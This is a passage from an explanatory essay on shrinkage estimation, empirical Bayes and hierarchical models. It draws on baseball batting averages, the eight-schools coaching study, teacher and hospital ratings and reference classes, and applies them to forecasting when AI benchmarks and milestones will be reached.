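In this test, James–Stein gives every player's average the same weight. Two other methods assume that players' abilities follow a bell curve and give more weight to the averages of players with more at-bats. To estimate τ, one of them, the method of moments, counts every player about equally, while the other, maximum likelihood, relies mostly on players with many at-bats. A fourth method, nonparametric empirical Bayes, makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution of abilities.

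The table gives each method's total squared error as a fraction of the error from using a player's own first-half average. Brown subtracted the part of the error due to luck in the second half, which no method could predict.

| Method | All batters | Non-pitchers | Pitchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own average | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Group average | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| James–Stein | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
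| Bell curve, method of moments | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Bell curve, maximum likelihood | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Nonparametric empirical Bayes | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.21 |

The player's own average was the worst predictor in every column. But when Brown analyzed all batters together, maximum likelihood did worse than ignoring individual records. A fully Bayesian version of the bell-curve model did only slightly better than maximum likelihood, at 0.88.

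Two of the model's assumptions were false. It assumes that the distribution of abilities has a single hump, but this one had two, because teams do not choose pitchers for their batting. Pitchers averaged .153 in the first half, compared with .255 for everyone else. The model also assumes that the amount of evidence on a player is unrelated to the player's ability, but better hitters got more at-bats. The maximum likelihood estimate of τ therefore depended mainly on the regular hitters, who were much alike, and the model shrank everyone almost completely to a single value. Benchmarks may well have a similar problem, since one that saturates quickly leaves few scores to extrapolate from.

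Separating pitchers from the other batters removed most of this difficulty. By Brown's figures, predicting with two group averages instead of one cuts the squared error by about two-thirds, while the best formula applied to the undivided group cuts it by only about 40%. The nonparametric method did well on all batters because it partly detected the two groups from the data, but it was the weakest of the pooling methods on pitchers, perhaps because there were only 81 of them.

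Within each group, the group average did about as well as any of the formulas. The raw average was clearly the worst method, but Brown's simulations suggested that the ranking of the others could easily change from one season to another.

Brown also estimated how long it would take for a player's own average to predict as accurately as the group's. With all batters in one group, it would take a little over three and a half months. Among non-pitchers alone it would take one and a half seasons, and among pitchers nearly three and a half seasons. A case's own record takes much longer to predict better than the base rate when the group is homogeneous, provided the group has enough cases to estimate that rate.

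These waiting times assume that a player's ability stays constant. Brown found no convincing evidence that ability changes from month to month, although 32 of 419 players seemed to vary over ten-day periods.

### Clemente and the limits of the guarantee

Stein's theorem is about total error, so pooling can lower the total while raising the error for some members of the group. Clemente hit .400 over his first 45 at-bats. Pooling lowered his estimate to .294, and he hit .346 over the rest of the season, so the pooled estimate was too low by about as much as the raw average was too high. Anyone who followed baseball knew from earlier seasons that he was much better than most of the other 17 players, but the formula used only the 45 at-bats.

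One player's season involves a lot of luck, so a simulation in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* shows the effect more clearly. Nine of its ten true values lay between −0.81 and 1.89, and the tenth was 4. Over 1,000 runs with σ equal to 1, shrinking towards zero reduced the average total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13. It reduced the error for each of the nine but nearly doubled it for the tenth, from 1.08 to 2.04. Some statistical models of football results similarly shrink their estimates for the strongest teams too much.

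The damage to one case can be much worse than this. Stein calculated roughly that the expected squared error for one unlucky member of a large group could reach Nσ²/4, where N is the number of cases. For the group of 18 players, Efron and Morris put the worst case at 4.60 times the expected squared error of the raw average.

Their remedy, limited translation, stops shrinking an estimate once it has moved a set distance from the raw value. With the limit at 0.68σ, the worst case falls from 4.60 to 1.52, and the method keeps 80% of the expected savings from pooling. The prediction for Clemente becomes .351, close to the .346 he achieved. A looser limit gives .334.

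The limit makes predictions worse for players whose early results were just unlucky. Thurman Munson began the season at .178 and hit .316 afterwards. Full pooling raised his prediction to .244, but the tighter limit raised it only to .218. Over all 18 players, total error was slightly lower with the looser limit than with full pooling, and higher with the tighter limit. A fixed limit applies equally to Clemente and Munson, since both had extreme early averages. Their records from earlier seasons might have distinguished them.

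Efron and Morris recommended similar compromises when the prior is known, because an ordinary Bayesian estimate also has a large expected error if the true value is far from the prior mean. In the benchmark example, pooling moved a forecast of 84 months to about 61, and limiting the movement to one σ, or 8 months, would give 76. The limit improves the estimate only if the forecaster's extreme predictions are right more often than wrong, and there would be few such predictions to judge by.

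### A single AI milestone

Someone who asks when RoboDojo's score will pass 90% may not care about the total error over many benchmarks. Stein wrote that if only one unknown matters, the others "cannot make our task any easier". Vassend and colleagues illustrate the point with two imaginary statisticians, Ms. Multi-Tasker and Mr. One-at-a-Timer, who have the same three sets of data. Ms. Multi-Tasker shrinks her estimates because she wants the smallest total error. Stein's theorem gives Mr. One-at-a-Timer no reason to shrink his, since he cares about each problem for its own sake. A government preparing for one AI capability is in Mr. One-at-a-Timer's position, because better forecasts of other milestones do not make up for a bad forecast of that one.

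Most forecasters, however, answer many questions. Total error matters to a tournament entrant or a group that publishes dates for thirty benchmarks, and some versions of the theorem let some errors count more than others. But the theorem assumes that all the measurements are available before anyone makes an estimate, while forecasters answer questions as they arise. Stein raised this problem in 1956 and was not sure whether a better method must exist when people have to make each estimate immediately. He expected, though, that some scheme could bring considerable gains when the true values were near the target and do little harm when they were not.

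Total error may matter to the forecaster, but a reader who relies on just one of the thirty dates needs an argument that applies to a single case, and the Bayesian argument does. Suppose nothing the forecaster knows distinguishes RoboDojo from earlier robot benchmarks, apart from the evidence already in the case-specific forecast. Statisticians call such cases exchangeable, meaning swapping their labels would not change the forecast. The distribution of earlier lifetimes is then a reasonable prior for RoboDojo's lifetime, and the usual weight is the best one for this single forecast.

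Unlike Stein's theorem, the Bayesian argument requires a belief that the group's distribution describes the case at hand. Vassend and colleagues show that a Bayesian who thinks several quantities are unrelated has no reason to pool them, even to reduce the total error, so the cars in Chicago would get their own estimate. People may disagree about whether an AI milestone is an ordinary member of its reference class or an exception like Clemente, and the scatter of past cases cannot settle this. The evidence that Clemente was an exception came from earlier seasons, outside the data that Efron and Morris pooled. A forecaster who wants to exempt a milestone from its base rate needs similar outside evidence, because an extreme case-specific forecast could just as easily be an error.

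## When past cases are few: evidence from education

Empirical Bayes treats its estimate of the between-case spread τ as exact. That is usually safe with hundreds of baseball players, but a reference class for an AI forecast often holds only five or ten cases. RoboDojo's base rate, for example, comes from four robot benchmarks. Their lifetimes have a standard deviation of about 6 months, if the one that lasted at most 12 months is counted as 12. If lifetimes follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for τ runs from about 3 to 22 months. A forecast with a typical error of 8 months would get a weight of 0.15 at the bottom of that range and almost 0.9 at the top.

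### Eight coaching programmes

Statisticians usually illustrate this problem with a study of coaching for the SAT, an American college entrance test with scores from 200 to 800. Eight schools each ran a randomized experiment on a coaching programme. In *Estimation in Parallel Randomized Experiments*, Rubin (1981) combined the results to get a better estimate for each programme, including the one that seemed to have worked best. Each effect is the difference that coaching made to scores on the verbal part of the test, adjusted by regression for pupils' scores on a preliminary version (*Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models*, 2021).

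The table gives the eight results in points, followed by three sets of pooled estimates.

| School | Estimated effect | Standard error | Pooled with τ = 0 | Pooled with τ = 10 | Averaged over τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 15 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| C | −3 | 16 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| D | 7 | 11 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| E | −1 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| F | 1 | 11 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| G | 18 | 10 | 8 | 13 | 11 |
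| H | 12 | 18 | 8 | 9 | 8 |

School A's programme looks far better than school C's, but the standard errors are large. The average effect, with more weight on the more precise results, is 7.7 points. To test whether the programmes really differ, one can divide each school's distance from that average by its standard error, then square the results and add them up. The total would be about 7 on average if all eight programmes were equally effective, and it is 4.7. As *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) notes, the results vary no more than would be expected from chance alone.

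The most likely value of τ is therefore zero, so empirical Bayes pools completely and gives every school the same estimate, 7.7 points with a standard error of 4.1. School A's programme raised scores by 28 points in its own experiment, yet this estimate implies only about a 2% chance that its true effect is above 16. That is far too confident, because the data fit moderate differences between programmes nearly as well as they fit identical programmes. The results are 80% as likely with a τ of 5 points as with a τ of zero, and 40% as likely with a τ of 10.

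### Averaging over the possible spreads

A full Bayesian analysis gives τ a prior instead of fixing it at one value. It calculates the pooled estimates for each possible value of τ, as in the benchmark example, and then averages them, giving more weight to values of τ that fit the data better and are more plausible under the prior.

With a prior that treats all positive values of τ as equally plausible, τ has a posterior mean of 6.6 points and about a one in five chance of exceeding 10. School A's estimate rises from 7.7 to 11.4 points. Its standard deviation changes more, doubling from 4.1 to 8.3, and the chance that its true effect exceeds 16 points rises from 2% to 24%. Part of this extra uncertainty is present at any single value of τ above zero, and the rest arises because different values of τ give different estimates.

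Rubin also suggested checking such a model by using the fitted model to simulate new results for the same eight schools many times. The analyst then looks at whether the real results would stand out among the simulated ones. The check is weak with only eight schools, but it can catch a model that is badly wrong.

### Choosing a prior for τ

The full Bayesian answer depends on the prior for τ, and this prior matters more when there are fewer cases. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, compared several priors on the eight schools. A good prior has to be reasonable at both ends of τ's range, because the data constrain τ only weakly there.

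The data can never rule out a τ of zero, since noise alone could have produced the differences between cases. The likelihood levels off as τ approaches zero, so the prior alone determines the shape of the posterior there, as *Income, education, and other poverty-related variables* (2023) also points out. A prior that is uniform on the logarithm of τ puts infinite weight next to zero, so the calculation breaks down, even though such a prior seems natural for a quantity that must be positive. Software manuals long recommended a similar prior, the inverse-gamma, as a neutral default. Gelman tried a version concentrated between 0.5 and 5 points, and the posterior for the eight schools reproduced it.

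The trouble at the high end is that a few cases cannot rule out a very large τ. Three priors deal with this differently:

- The uniform prior treats all positive values alike. With only one or two cases it leads to an infinite τ and no pooling at all, which matches Stein's result that pooling needs at least three quantities.
- The half-normal prior is the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero. The user sets its scale, and about two-thirds of the probability lies below that value.
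- The half-Cauchy prior has a similar peak at zero but falls away much more slowly. Half its probability lies below the scale. If both scales are 25, the half-Cauchy's height at a τ of 100 is still 6% of its peak, while the half-normal's is 0.03%.

Gelman considered 100 points a realistic upper limit for τ in the coaching study. With all eight schools and a uniform prior, the posterior probability that τ exceeds even 20 is small. When he kept only the first three schools, the posterior had a very long tail, with a 14% chance that τ exceeds 100. A half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 25 reduces this chance to about 0.5%. With the uniform prior, the model would pool the three schools too little.

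He advised starting with the uniform prior if there are at least five or so cases. With fewer, he recommended the half-Cauchy, with a scale that is "high but not off the scale", and he advised against the inverse-gamma in either situation. He also regarded these defaults as provisional. If the posterior looks absurd, the analyst must know something that the prior left out, and should add it to the prior.

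Opinions about the best default have changed since then. Polson and Scott (2012) gave further arguments for the half-Cauchy in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*. By the time of the 2018 blog post *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, Gelman preferred a half-normal. The post also describes priors for people who want a single value of τ to use in the simple formula. These priors keep the most likely value above zero, so eight results like Rubin's no longer force complete pooling.

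The choice among sensible priors makes little difference with eight cases. *Amortized Bayesian Inference on Multilevel Models of Arbitrary Structure* (2026), which still uses the eight schools as a test, gives τ a half-normal prior with a scale of 20. Replacing the uniform prior with this one, and changing nothing else, lowers school A's estimate only from 11.4 to 11.0. With three or four cases, a forecaster should try two or three priors and report how much the estimate changes.

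### The benchmark example with τ unknown

In the invented benchmark example, the group mean was 24 months, the forecast was 12 and the forecaster's typical error was 8. Now suppose there are only a few past benchmarks, and τ might be 3, 10 or 25 months.

| τ, months | Weight on the forecast | Pooled estimate, months | Standard deviation, months | Chance of saturation within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
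| 3 | 0.12 | 22.5 | 2.8 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 16.7 | 6.2 | 23% |
| 25 | 0.91 | 13.1 | 7.6 | 44% |

The pooled estimate moves by more than nine months, and the chance of saturation within a year changes much more, from practically nothing to nearly one half. If the forecaster finds the three values of τ equally likely given all the evidence, the average estimate is 17.4 months, with a standard deviation of 7.1 months and a 22% chance of saturation within a year. That is close to the answer for a τ of 10. But a forecaster whose few past benchmarks happened to have similar lifetimes might have settled on a τ of 3 and told a client there was nothing to prepare for this year.

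These figures still treat the 24-month mean as known. With five past benchmarks and a τ of 10, the mean has a standard error of about four and a half months, which a full analysis would include.

Choosing a prior on τ requires some of the judgement that the calculation was meant to replace. But the forecaster is judging how much benchmarks of this kind differ, and can do that before seeing the case at hand. Others can then dispute the judgement with evidence from elsewhere, such as the lifetimes of language-model benchmarks.

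### Teacher scores and the limits of shrinkage

So far we have assumed that the errors in the case-specific evidence average out to zero. The long argument over rating American teachers by their pupils' test results shows what happens if they do not.

A teacher's value-added score starts with a prediction of how each pupil will do, based on earlier test scores and often on family background. The raw score is the average gap between the pupils' actual and predicted results. Analysts then usually shrink it towards the average teacher's score, as in Kelley's formula, so an unusual score is shrunk more for a teacher with one class of 20 pupils than for one with five years of classes.

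If the shrinkage is right and the scores are unbiased, a predicted gap of 10 points between two teachers should, on average, become a real gap of 10 points. Raw scores would fail this test even without bias, because they exaggerate the differences. The economists Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger published such a test from Los Angeles in 2008. They calculated scores from earlier years, randomly assigned teachers to 156 classrooms and compared the pupils' later results with the predictions. Scores that adjusted for pupils' earlier results showed no detectable bias, though an experiment of this size could have missed a modest one. The experiment randomly assigned teachers only within schools, so it could not test comparisons between teachers at different schools.

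Outside experiments, head teachers do not assign pupils at random. They may give the strongest pupils to the best teachers, or the most difficult ones to teachers who can manage them. *An Evaluation of Empirical Bayes’s Estimation of Value-Added Teacher Performance Measures* (Guarino, Maxfield and colleagues, 2015) used simulated and real pupil data to study how well different methods rank teachers. Empirical Bayes did well when assignment was random and worse when it was not. Methods that explicitly controlled for how pupils were assigned did best under non-random assignment, and shrinkage alone did little to improve the rankings.

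The usual empirical Bayes model assumes that a teacher's skill is unrelated to the pupils' earlier scores. If good teachers get good pupils, the model attributes some of the teachers' contribution to the pupils. Shrinkage then pulls all the teachers' estimates toward the average without correcting this mistake.

Researchers still disagree about how large this bias is. One test uses teachers who move between schools or year groups. When a better-rated teacher arrives, results should rise, but the same pupils' scores from the year before should not. The economist Jesse Rothstein found that the earlier scores rose too, which suggests that the new teachers were getting better pupils. Bacher-Hicks, Kane and Staiger (2014), in *Validating Teacher Effect Estimates Using Changes in Teacher Assignments in Los Angeles*, replied that the pattern can arise mechanically, because the same test results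 may enter both the teacher's rating and the pupils' earlier scores. Both sides accept the correlation but disagree about its cause, so a better estimate of the weight would not settle the disagreement.

Forecasters can have the same problem. If a forecaster's dates for AI milestones are on average six months too early, giving those dates a weight of 0.61 leaves the pooled estimates 3.7 months too early. The forecaster should subtract the average past error before pooling. Someone without a record on comparable questions cannot do this and has no good way to tell bias from an unusual case.

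### School league tables and the passage of time

England publishes tables of secondary schools' exam results, partly to help parents choose a school. Leckie and Goldstein (2009), in *The Limitations of Using School League Tables to Inform School Choice*, pointed out that parents need to know how schools will perform in the future, which the tables don't show. Parents whose child would start secondary school in 2009 had the 2007 results, but their child would not take the exams until 2014, so they needed a forecast seven years beyond the latest data.

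Leckie and Goldstein first estimated each school's effect on its 2007 pupils, allowing for the pupils' earlier test results and background. The 266 schools in their sample were large enough that shrinkage hardly mattered. Their model gave the average for all schools about as much weight as nine extra pupils, and the median school had 190 pupils in a year. For 63% of schools, the 95% interval for the effect excluded the average.

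They then measured how well the effects lasted. The correlation between a school's effects in two different years was 0.89 for years one apart and 0.64 for years five apart. To turn a 2007 estimate into a forecast, they multiplied it by this correlation and by the usual weight. Under Kahneman and Tversky's rule for ranges, a correlation of 0.64 means that even perfect knowledge of a school's current effect would leave a forecast five years ahead with 77% of the original spread.

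A 2007 school effect of 0.30 standard deviations of pupils' scores above average is equivalent to a little over half a grade in each of eight exams. For a school of median size with that effect, the 95% interval for 2007 runs from about 0.21 to 0.39, so the school is clearly above average. Its forecast for 2014 is 0.19, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.52, which includes the average. Across the whole sample, the intervals for 2014 were 3.5 times as wide as those for 2007. Only 9 of the 266 schools still differed clearly from the average, and the share of pairs of schools that Leckie and Goldstein could tell apart fell from 63% to 2%.

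Even these figures are somewhat optimistic. The data covered only six years, so the researchers used the five-year correlation for a seven-year forecast. When they also adjusted for the ability of a school's intake, as the official tables did, the five-year correlation fell to 0.40 and they could not tell any two schools apart. They thought this adjustment was wrong for parents, who want to know where their child will do well, whatever the reason. They also assumed that schools would change as much after 2007 as they had before.

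The extra shrinkage multiplied every school's estimate by the same number, so it did not change their order. The analysis was useful mainly because it gave intervals that reflected the uncertainty about future results, and the same may be true of many AI forecasts with few precedents. Leckie and Goldstein (2011), in *Understanding uncertainty in school league tables*, went on to develop a simulation method and charts for communicating this uncertainty. The official tables gave 95% intervals only for past results, so a reader who relied on them would still have been far too confident about the future. Readers would make the same mistake if they used a table of current performance to guess which AI companies or models will lead in five years.

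An estimate with a wide interval can still be useful. If two schools of median size differed by 0.30 in 2007, the better one has nearly an 80% chance of being better in 2014. A parent with no other information should choose it. But Leckie and Goldstein advise giving the tables little weight compared with inspection reports and local knowledge, and either could reasonably outweigh a forecast this uncertain.

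## Choosing which past cases belong together

In Brown's baseball data, separating pitchers from other batters reduced prediction error more than applying the best formula to the undivided group, so the choice of group can matter more than the calculation that follows it. A forecaster of AI milestones has fewer past cases than Brown had, and no division as obvious as the one between pitchers and other batters.

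### Exchangeability

Pooling is justified when the forecaster regards the true values of the cases as exchangeable. For two benchmarks, A and B, this means thinking it just as likely that A lasts one year and B three as that B lasts one year and A three. For n benchmarks with unknown lifetimes θ₁ to θₙ, it means that for every reordering π of the numbers 1 to n:

p(θ₁, …, θₙ) = p(θ_π(1), …, θ_π(n))

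Exchangeable benchmarks can have very different lifetimes, as long as the forecaster cannot say in advance which will last longest. Their lifetimes are usually not independent. If the first five each lasted 30 months, a forecaster who was unsure of the average would raise the estimate for the sixth toward 30 months. Someone who thought the lifetimes were independent would learn nothing from past cases, and so would have no use for a base rate.

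In the 1930s the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem that connects exchangeability to hierarchical models. If a forecaster regards an endless series of cases as exchangeable, the forecaster's probabilities are the same as if each true value were drawn independently from one shared but unknown distribution. This is a hierarchical model, and the priors for μ and τ describe the uncertainty about that distribution. The forecaster does not need to believe that any physical process draws benchmark lifetimes at random.

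The theorem does not specify the shape of the distribution, so it does not justify assuming a bell curve. Someone who knew nothing about the positions of Brown's batters could reasonably have treated them as exchangeable, but the shared distribution would have needed two peaks.

The theorem can also fail for a short, closed list of cases. Suppose five companies are racing to reach a milestone and a forecaster cannot tell them apart. Swapping their names does not change the forecast, so their chances of being first are exchangeable. But one company's win rules out the others, and independent draws from a shared distribution cannot produce that pattern.

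In an infinite exchangeable sequence, no two cases can be negatively correlated. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (Lin, Frei and de la Peña, 2026) uses this fact to check the assumption of exchangeability for MMLU, a general-knowledge test. A model that does well on abstract algebra is also likely to do well on formal logic. If models that did better in one subject tended to do worse in another, the assumption would fail. Forecasters should be similarly careful about pooling milestones that need the same limited researchers and computers, because early success on one could delay another.

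### What the forecaster knows

Whether cases are exchangeable depends on what the forecaster knows about them. Someone who sees only the letters A to H in Rubin's coaching study has no reason to expect a larger effect at school A than at school C. If a teacher knew that school A's pupils had twice as many hours of coaching, the eight effects would not be exchangeable for that teacher, even though the schools and the results are the same.

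The teacher can restore exchangeability by adding the hours to the model as a predictor:

true effect = a + b × hours + remainder

The remainders are exchangeable if the teacher knows nothing else that distinguishes the schools. Partial pooling then moves each school's estimate towards the effect that the model predicts for its hours of coaching, instead of towards the average of all eight. The between-case spread τ is now the standard deviation of the remainders. If hours matter, τ is smaller than before, so the model pulls each estimate more strongly towards a better target.

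The invented benchmark example shows how much such knowledge can change an answer. The group of all benchmarks had a mean of 24 months and a spread of 10. With a forecast of 12 months and a typical error of 8, the pooled estimate was 16.7 months. Suppose the forecaster then notices that the new benchmark tests software engineering, and that past software benchmarks had a mean of 14 months and a spread of 5. The weight on the forecast is now 25 / (25 + 64), or 0.28, and the pooled estimate is:

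0.28 × 12 + 0.72 × 14 ≈ 13.4 months

The standard deviation falls from 6.2 to 4.2 months, and the chance of saturation within a year rises from 23% to 37%. The estimate ends up closer to the forecast, even though the forecast gets less than half its former weight, because the group mean has moved by ten months.

Changing the group also brings back the risk of counting the base rate twice. In an extreme case, a forecaster might predict 14 months for every software benchmark only because that is the average. Those predictions would have a typical error of only 5 months, and the formula would treat them as separate evidence and reduce the standard deviation from 5 months to 3.5. Anyone who changes the group therefore needs to remeasure the forecaster's errors within the new group and check whether the forecasts distinguish between its members.

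### The reference class problem

Suppose experts wrote the questions in the new benchmark, and expert-written benchmarks last 30 months on average. The new benchmark then belongs to both the expert-written class and the software class, and one class's average is more than twice the other's. Nothing about the benchmark itself determines which class to use, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem.

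Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, advised using the narrowest class of cases with reliable statistics. This stops forecasters from ignoring relevant facts, but each added detail removes cases and makes the statistics less reliable. With enough details, the class contains only the new benchmark. The advice also doesn't help forecasters choose between software benchmarks and expert-written ones, since neither class contains the other. Expert-written software benchmarks would be a narrower class than either, but there may not be any past examples.

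A broader class can give a better estimate than a narrower one. Suppose 40 past benchmarks lasted for periods with a standard deviation of 10 months, and three of them were software benchmarks with a standard deviation of 5. The average of all 40 has a standard error of 1.6 months, and the average of the three has one of 2.9. If software benchmarks last two months less than benchmarks in general, the overall average is the better estimate of how long software benchmarks last, with an expected squared error of 6.5 compared with 8.3. If they last ten months less, the average of the three is far better. The forecaster has to choose a class without knowing the size of this difference.

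Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that changing the definition of probability would not remove the problem of choosing a reference class. The problem is plainest for frequentists, who define a probability as a frequency within a class. But people who define it as a ratio of equally possible outcomes have to decide how to divide up the possibilities. Those who treat it as the support that evidence gives to a claim must specify the evidence, and those who treat it as a physical tendency must say which features of the situation produce the tendency. People who treat it as personal belief can avoid the problem only by allowing almost any consistent set of beliefs, which gives a forecaster no guidance, and if they instead require beliefs to follow the statistics, they have to say which statistics.

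Hájek proposes treating all probabilities as conditional. A benchmark's chance of lasting two years given that it tests software can then differ from its chance given that experts wrote it, without contradiction. This removes the paradox, but a forecaster still has to decide which probability to act on. A Bayesian would say to condition on everything known about the benchmark. No record exists for that exact combination of features, so the probability has to come from a model.

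### Nested groups

A hierarchical model can use the narrow class and the broad one together. For example, the narrow classes might be types of benchmark, such as software or robotics, and the broad class all benchmarks. The model estimates each type's mean and pools it towards the overall mean, just as it pools individual benchmarks towards the mean for their type.

In the example, the standard deviation is 10 months overall and 5 months within a type. Variances add, so the variance between types is 100 − 25, or 75, a standard deviation of 8.7 months. The average of three past software benchmarks has a sampling variance of 25/3, or 8.3, so its weight is 75 / (75 + 8.3), or 0.9. The estimated mean for software is then 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 24, or 15 months. The table shows how the result depends on the number of past software benchmarks, assuming they always average 14 months. The last two columns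 include the forecast of 12 months.

| Past software benchmarks | Estimated mean for software, months | Pooled estimate, months | Remaining standard deviation, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 16.7 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 16.5 | 14.7 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 15.0 | 14.0 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 4.4 |
| Very many | 14.0 | 13.4 | 4.2 |

The forecaster no longer has to decide when the narrow class has enough cases to be reliable. In this example, even one past software benchmark moves the estimate by two months, because benchmarks differ much more between types than within a type.

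Nested groups also show which errors are likely to occur together. Lin and colleagues group MMLU's questions by subject and the subjects by broader domain, and criticise the common practice of treating all the answers as independent. In one illustration, a model has the same unknown chance of answering each of 2,000 questions correctly, and that chance has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Its score then has a standard deviation of about 5 points, but a calculation that assumes independence gives about 1. Similarly, a forecaster who publishes dates for thirty software benchmarks should expect many of the dates to be wrong in the same direction, because they all depend on one uncertain mean.

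A sceptic could rightly object that partial pooling only moves the choice from the reference class to the model. The forecaster still decides what the types are, which predictors to include and whether to assume the same spread within every type. Someone who sorted the same benchmarks by cost would get a different answer. *Multitudinous outside views* makes much the same point when it describes reference classes as products of models.

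In a comment on that essay, however, its author argues that the choice of class matters less with a good model. The example is Tesla's share price in 2020, which had risen so fast that no class of similar companies seemed useful. If share prices move roughly at random, the forecaster can start from the current price and look up how much similar shares usually vary, and several classes of share could then give acceptable answers.

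Nested groups help in a similar way. If a type turns out not to matter, its mean will be close to the others, and the model will pool it almost completely. But this works only if there are enough types to estimate how much they differ. With three or four, the spread between types is as uncertain as τ was in the coaching study.

### Italian football

In *Bayesian Hierarchical Modelling for the Prediction of Football Results*, Baio and Blangiardo (2009) modelled the 306 matches that 18 teams played in Italy's top league in 1991–92. In their model, a team's expected number of goals depends on its own attack, its opponent's defence and whether it is playing at home. They treated the teams' attack strengths as exchangeable draws from one bell curve and their defence strengths as exchangeable draws from another.

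The model moved the best and worst teams too far towards the middle, which Baio calls "overshrinkage". This can happen when most members of a group are alike and a few are exceptional. The ordinary teams keep the estimate of τ low, so the model attributes much of a champion's record to luck.

In *Bayesian hierarchical model for the prediction of football results* (2010), the same two statisticians replaced the single group with a mixture of three. *More football* (2012), a post from Baio's blog republished on R-bloggers, names the groups as top teams, average teams and strugglers. The statisticians gave each team a prior probability of belonging to each group and updated it with match results, rather than assigning teams by hand. The model could then shrink its estimate for a team that kept winning towards the average of the top teams instead of the league average.

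Baio reports that the mixture fitted the observed results better. This is weaker evidence than predicting new matches correctly, because a more flexible model usually fits the data used to build it more closely. The mixture also needs results to infer which group a team belongs to. An AI milestone that nobody has reached provides few such results, so the forecaster has to choose its group from other information or use a method that weakens pooling when a case conflicts with its group.

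### Small American hospitals

Until 2020, the US government's health insurance programme for older people, Medicare, ran a website called Hospital Compare. It reported how many heart attack patients died within 30 days at each hospital. Its model adjusted for patients' ages and illnesses, then assumed the remaining differences between hospitals came from a single bell curve. Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) examined the records of 208,157 patients at 3,629 hospitals and found that the model significantly underestimated death rates at small hospitals.

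A hospital that treats few heart attacks provides little evidence about its own death rate, so the model moved its estimate almost all the way to the national average. Three patients are too few to refute the estimate for a single hospital, but earlier research had consistently found higher death rates at hospitals that treat few such patients, and the Medicare records showed the same pattern. In *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, George, Ročková and colleagues (2015) ask whether the average risk reported for small hospitals was "a discovery or an assumption", and conclude that it was mistaken.

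They fitted several models to two years of records and used them to predict deaths in the next six months. They then looked at the fifth of hospitals with the fewest heart attack patients (at most 23 each in three years), which together had 1,302 patients in the test period. Because those patients were older and sicker than average, the researchers matched each one with five similar patients at the busiest fifth of hospitals.

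| | Smallest hospitals | Similar patients at the busiest hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Actual death rate | 28.3% | 19.8% |
| Predicted with one group for all hospitals | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| Predicted with number of patients as a predictor | 28.4% | 20.7% |

The original model predicted a gap of 1.5 percentage points, but the actual gap was 8.5. Adding the logarithm of the number of patients as a predictor removed most of the error. Estimates for small hospitals still shrank heavily, but towards the expected rate for hospitals of their size.

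The matching covered only recorded characteristics, so patients at small hospitals may have been sicker in ways that weren't recorded. This matters for judging whether sending patients elsewhere would save lives, but much less for prediction, which requires only that the association continue. George and colleagues explicitly avoid claiming that low volume causes deaths.

The relationship need not be a straight line, and the spread can also vary. Ross, Normand and Wang (2010), in *Hospital volume and 30 day mortality*, found lower death rates at busier hospitals for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and looked for the volume above which death rates stopped falling. George and colleagues got better predictions when they used a flexible curve and let τ depend on volume. They estimated that small hospitals differed more from one another than large ones did, with the spread among hospitals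 with 500 patients in three years about three-quarters of the spread among the very smallest.

Stein's theorem does not rule out this kind of failure, because it concerns only the total error. *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings* (Glance, 2020) reports that a white paper Medicare commissioned with a committee of statistical societies later recommended that developers consider "shrinkage targets", so that estimates for different kinds of hospital can shrink towards different averages.

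The hospital data also show that an average depends on what the analyst counts. Small hospitals are numerous but treat few people, so the average death rate across hospitals is higher than the average across patients. A forecaster who wants a base rate for missed release dates can likewise average over AI companies or over announcements. If companies that announce many products miss more of their dates, the average over announcements will be higher.

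### One milestone in several classes

A forecaster estimating when AI systems will do most routine software maintenance at large companies might compare this milestone with AI benchmarks, many of which saturate within a year or two. The milestone also resembles the adoption of business software, which can take years, and the spread of general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which took decades.

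These classes give different estimates partly because they measure different things. Benchmark lifetimes reflect what AI systems can do, while the history of electricity largely reflects how long organisations take to change. A weighted average of two years and thirty years would describe neither process. The forecaster should separately estimate how long it will take until AI systems can do the work and how long after that until companies rely on them, using past cases suited to each part.

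People can agree on the question and still disagree about which class to use. *Multitudinous outside views*, a 2020 essay, offers a guess at how two writers would choose a class for AI's impact over a decade. In that guess, the economist Robin Hanson would use supposedly revolutionary technologies that had not yet attracted much investment, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI risk, might use a greatly accelerated version of the evolution of intelligence. The first class no longer fits, because AI has attracted enormous investment since 2020. The second has one member at most, so nobody can estimate a spread from it. Putting both classes into a hierarchical model would not settle the disagreement, because the model would have almost no data on how far such analogies can be trusted.

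Overlapping classes are easier to handle when a forecaster has many past cases. Statisticians call groups crossed when each case belongs to several of them and none of the groups contains the others. In Baio and Blangiardo's football model, every score belongs to both the attacking team and the defending team. When Torino beat Ascoli 5–2 at home, the model had to estimate how much Torino's attack, Ascoli's defence and home advantage each contributed to the five goals. It could do so because Torino also played against other defences and Ascoli against other attacks.

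The same approach applies to the expert-written software benchmark. Software benchmarks last 10 months less than the overall mean of 24, and expert-written ones last 6 months more. If the two features are unrelated among past benchmarks and their effects add up, the expected lifetime is 24 − 10 + 6, or 20 months. If the remaining spread is 5 months, combining this estimate with the forecast of 12 gives 17.8 months, compared with 13.4 when the forecaster ignored who wrote the questions. If past expert-written benchmarks were mostly about subjects other than software, their longer average lifetime might partly reflect the subject. The model would then have to estimate both effects together, as it does for attack and defence.

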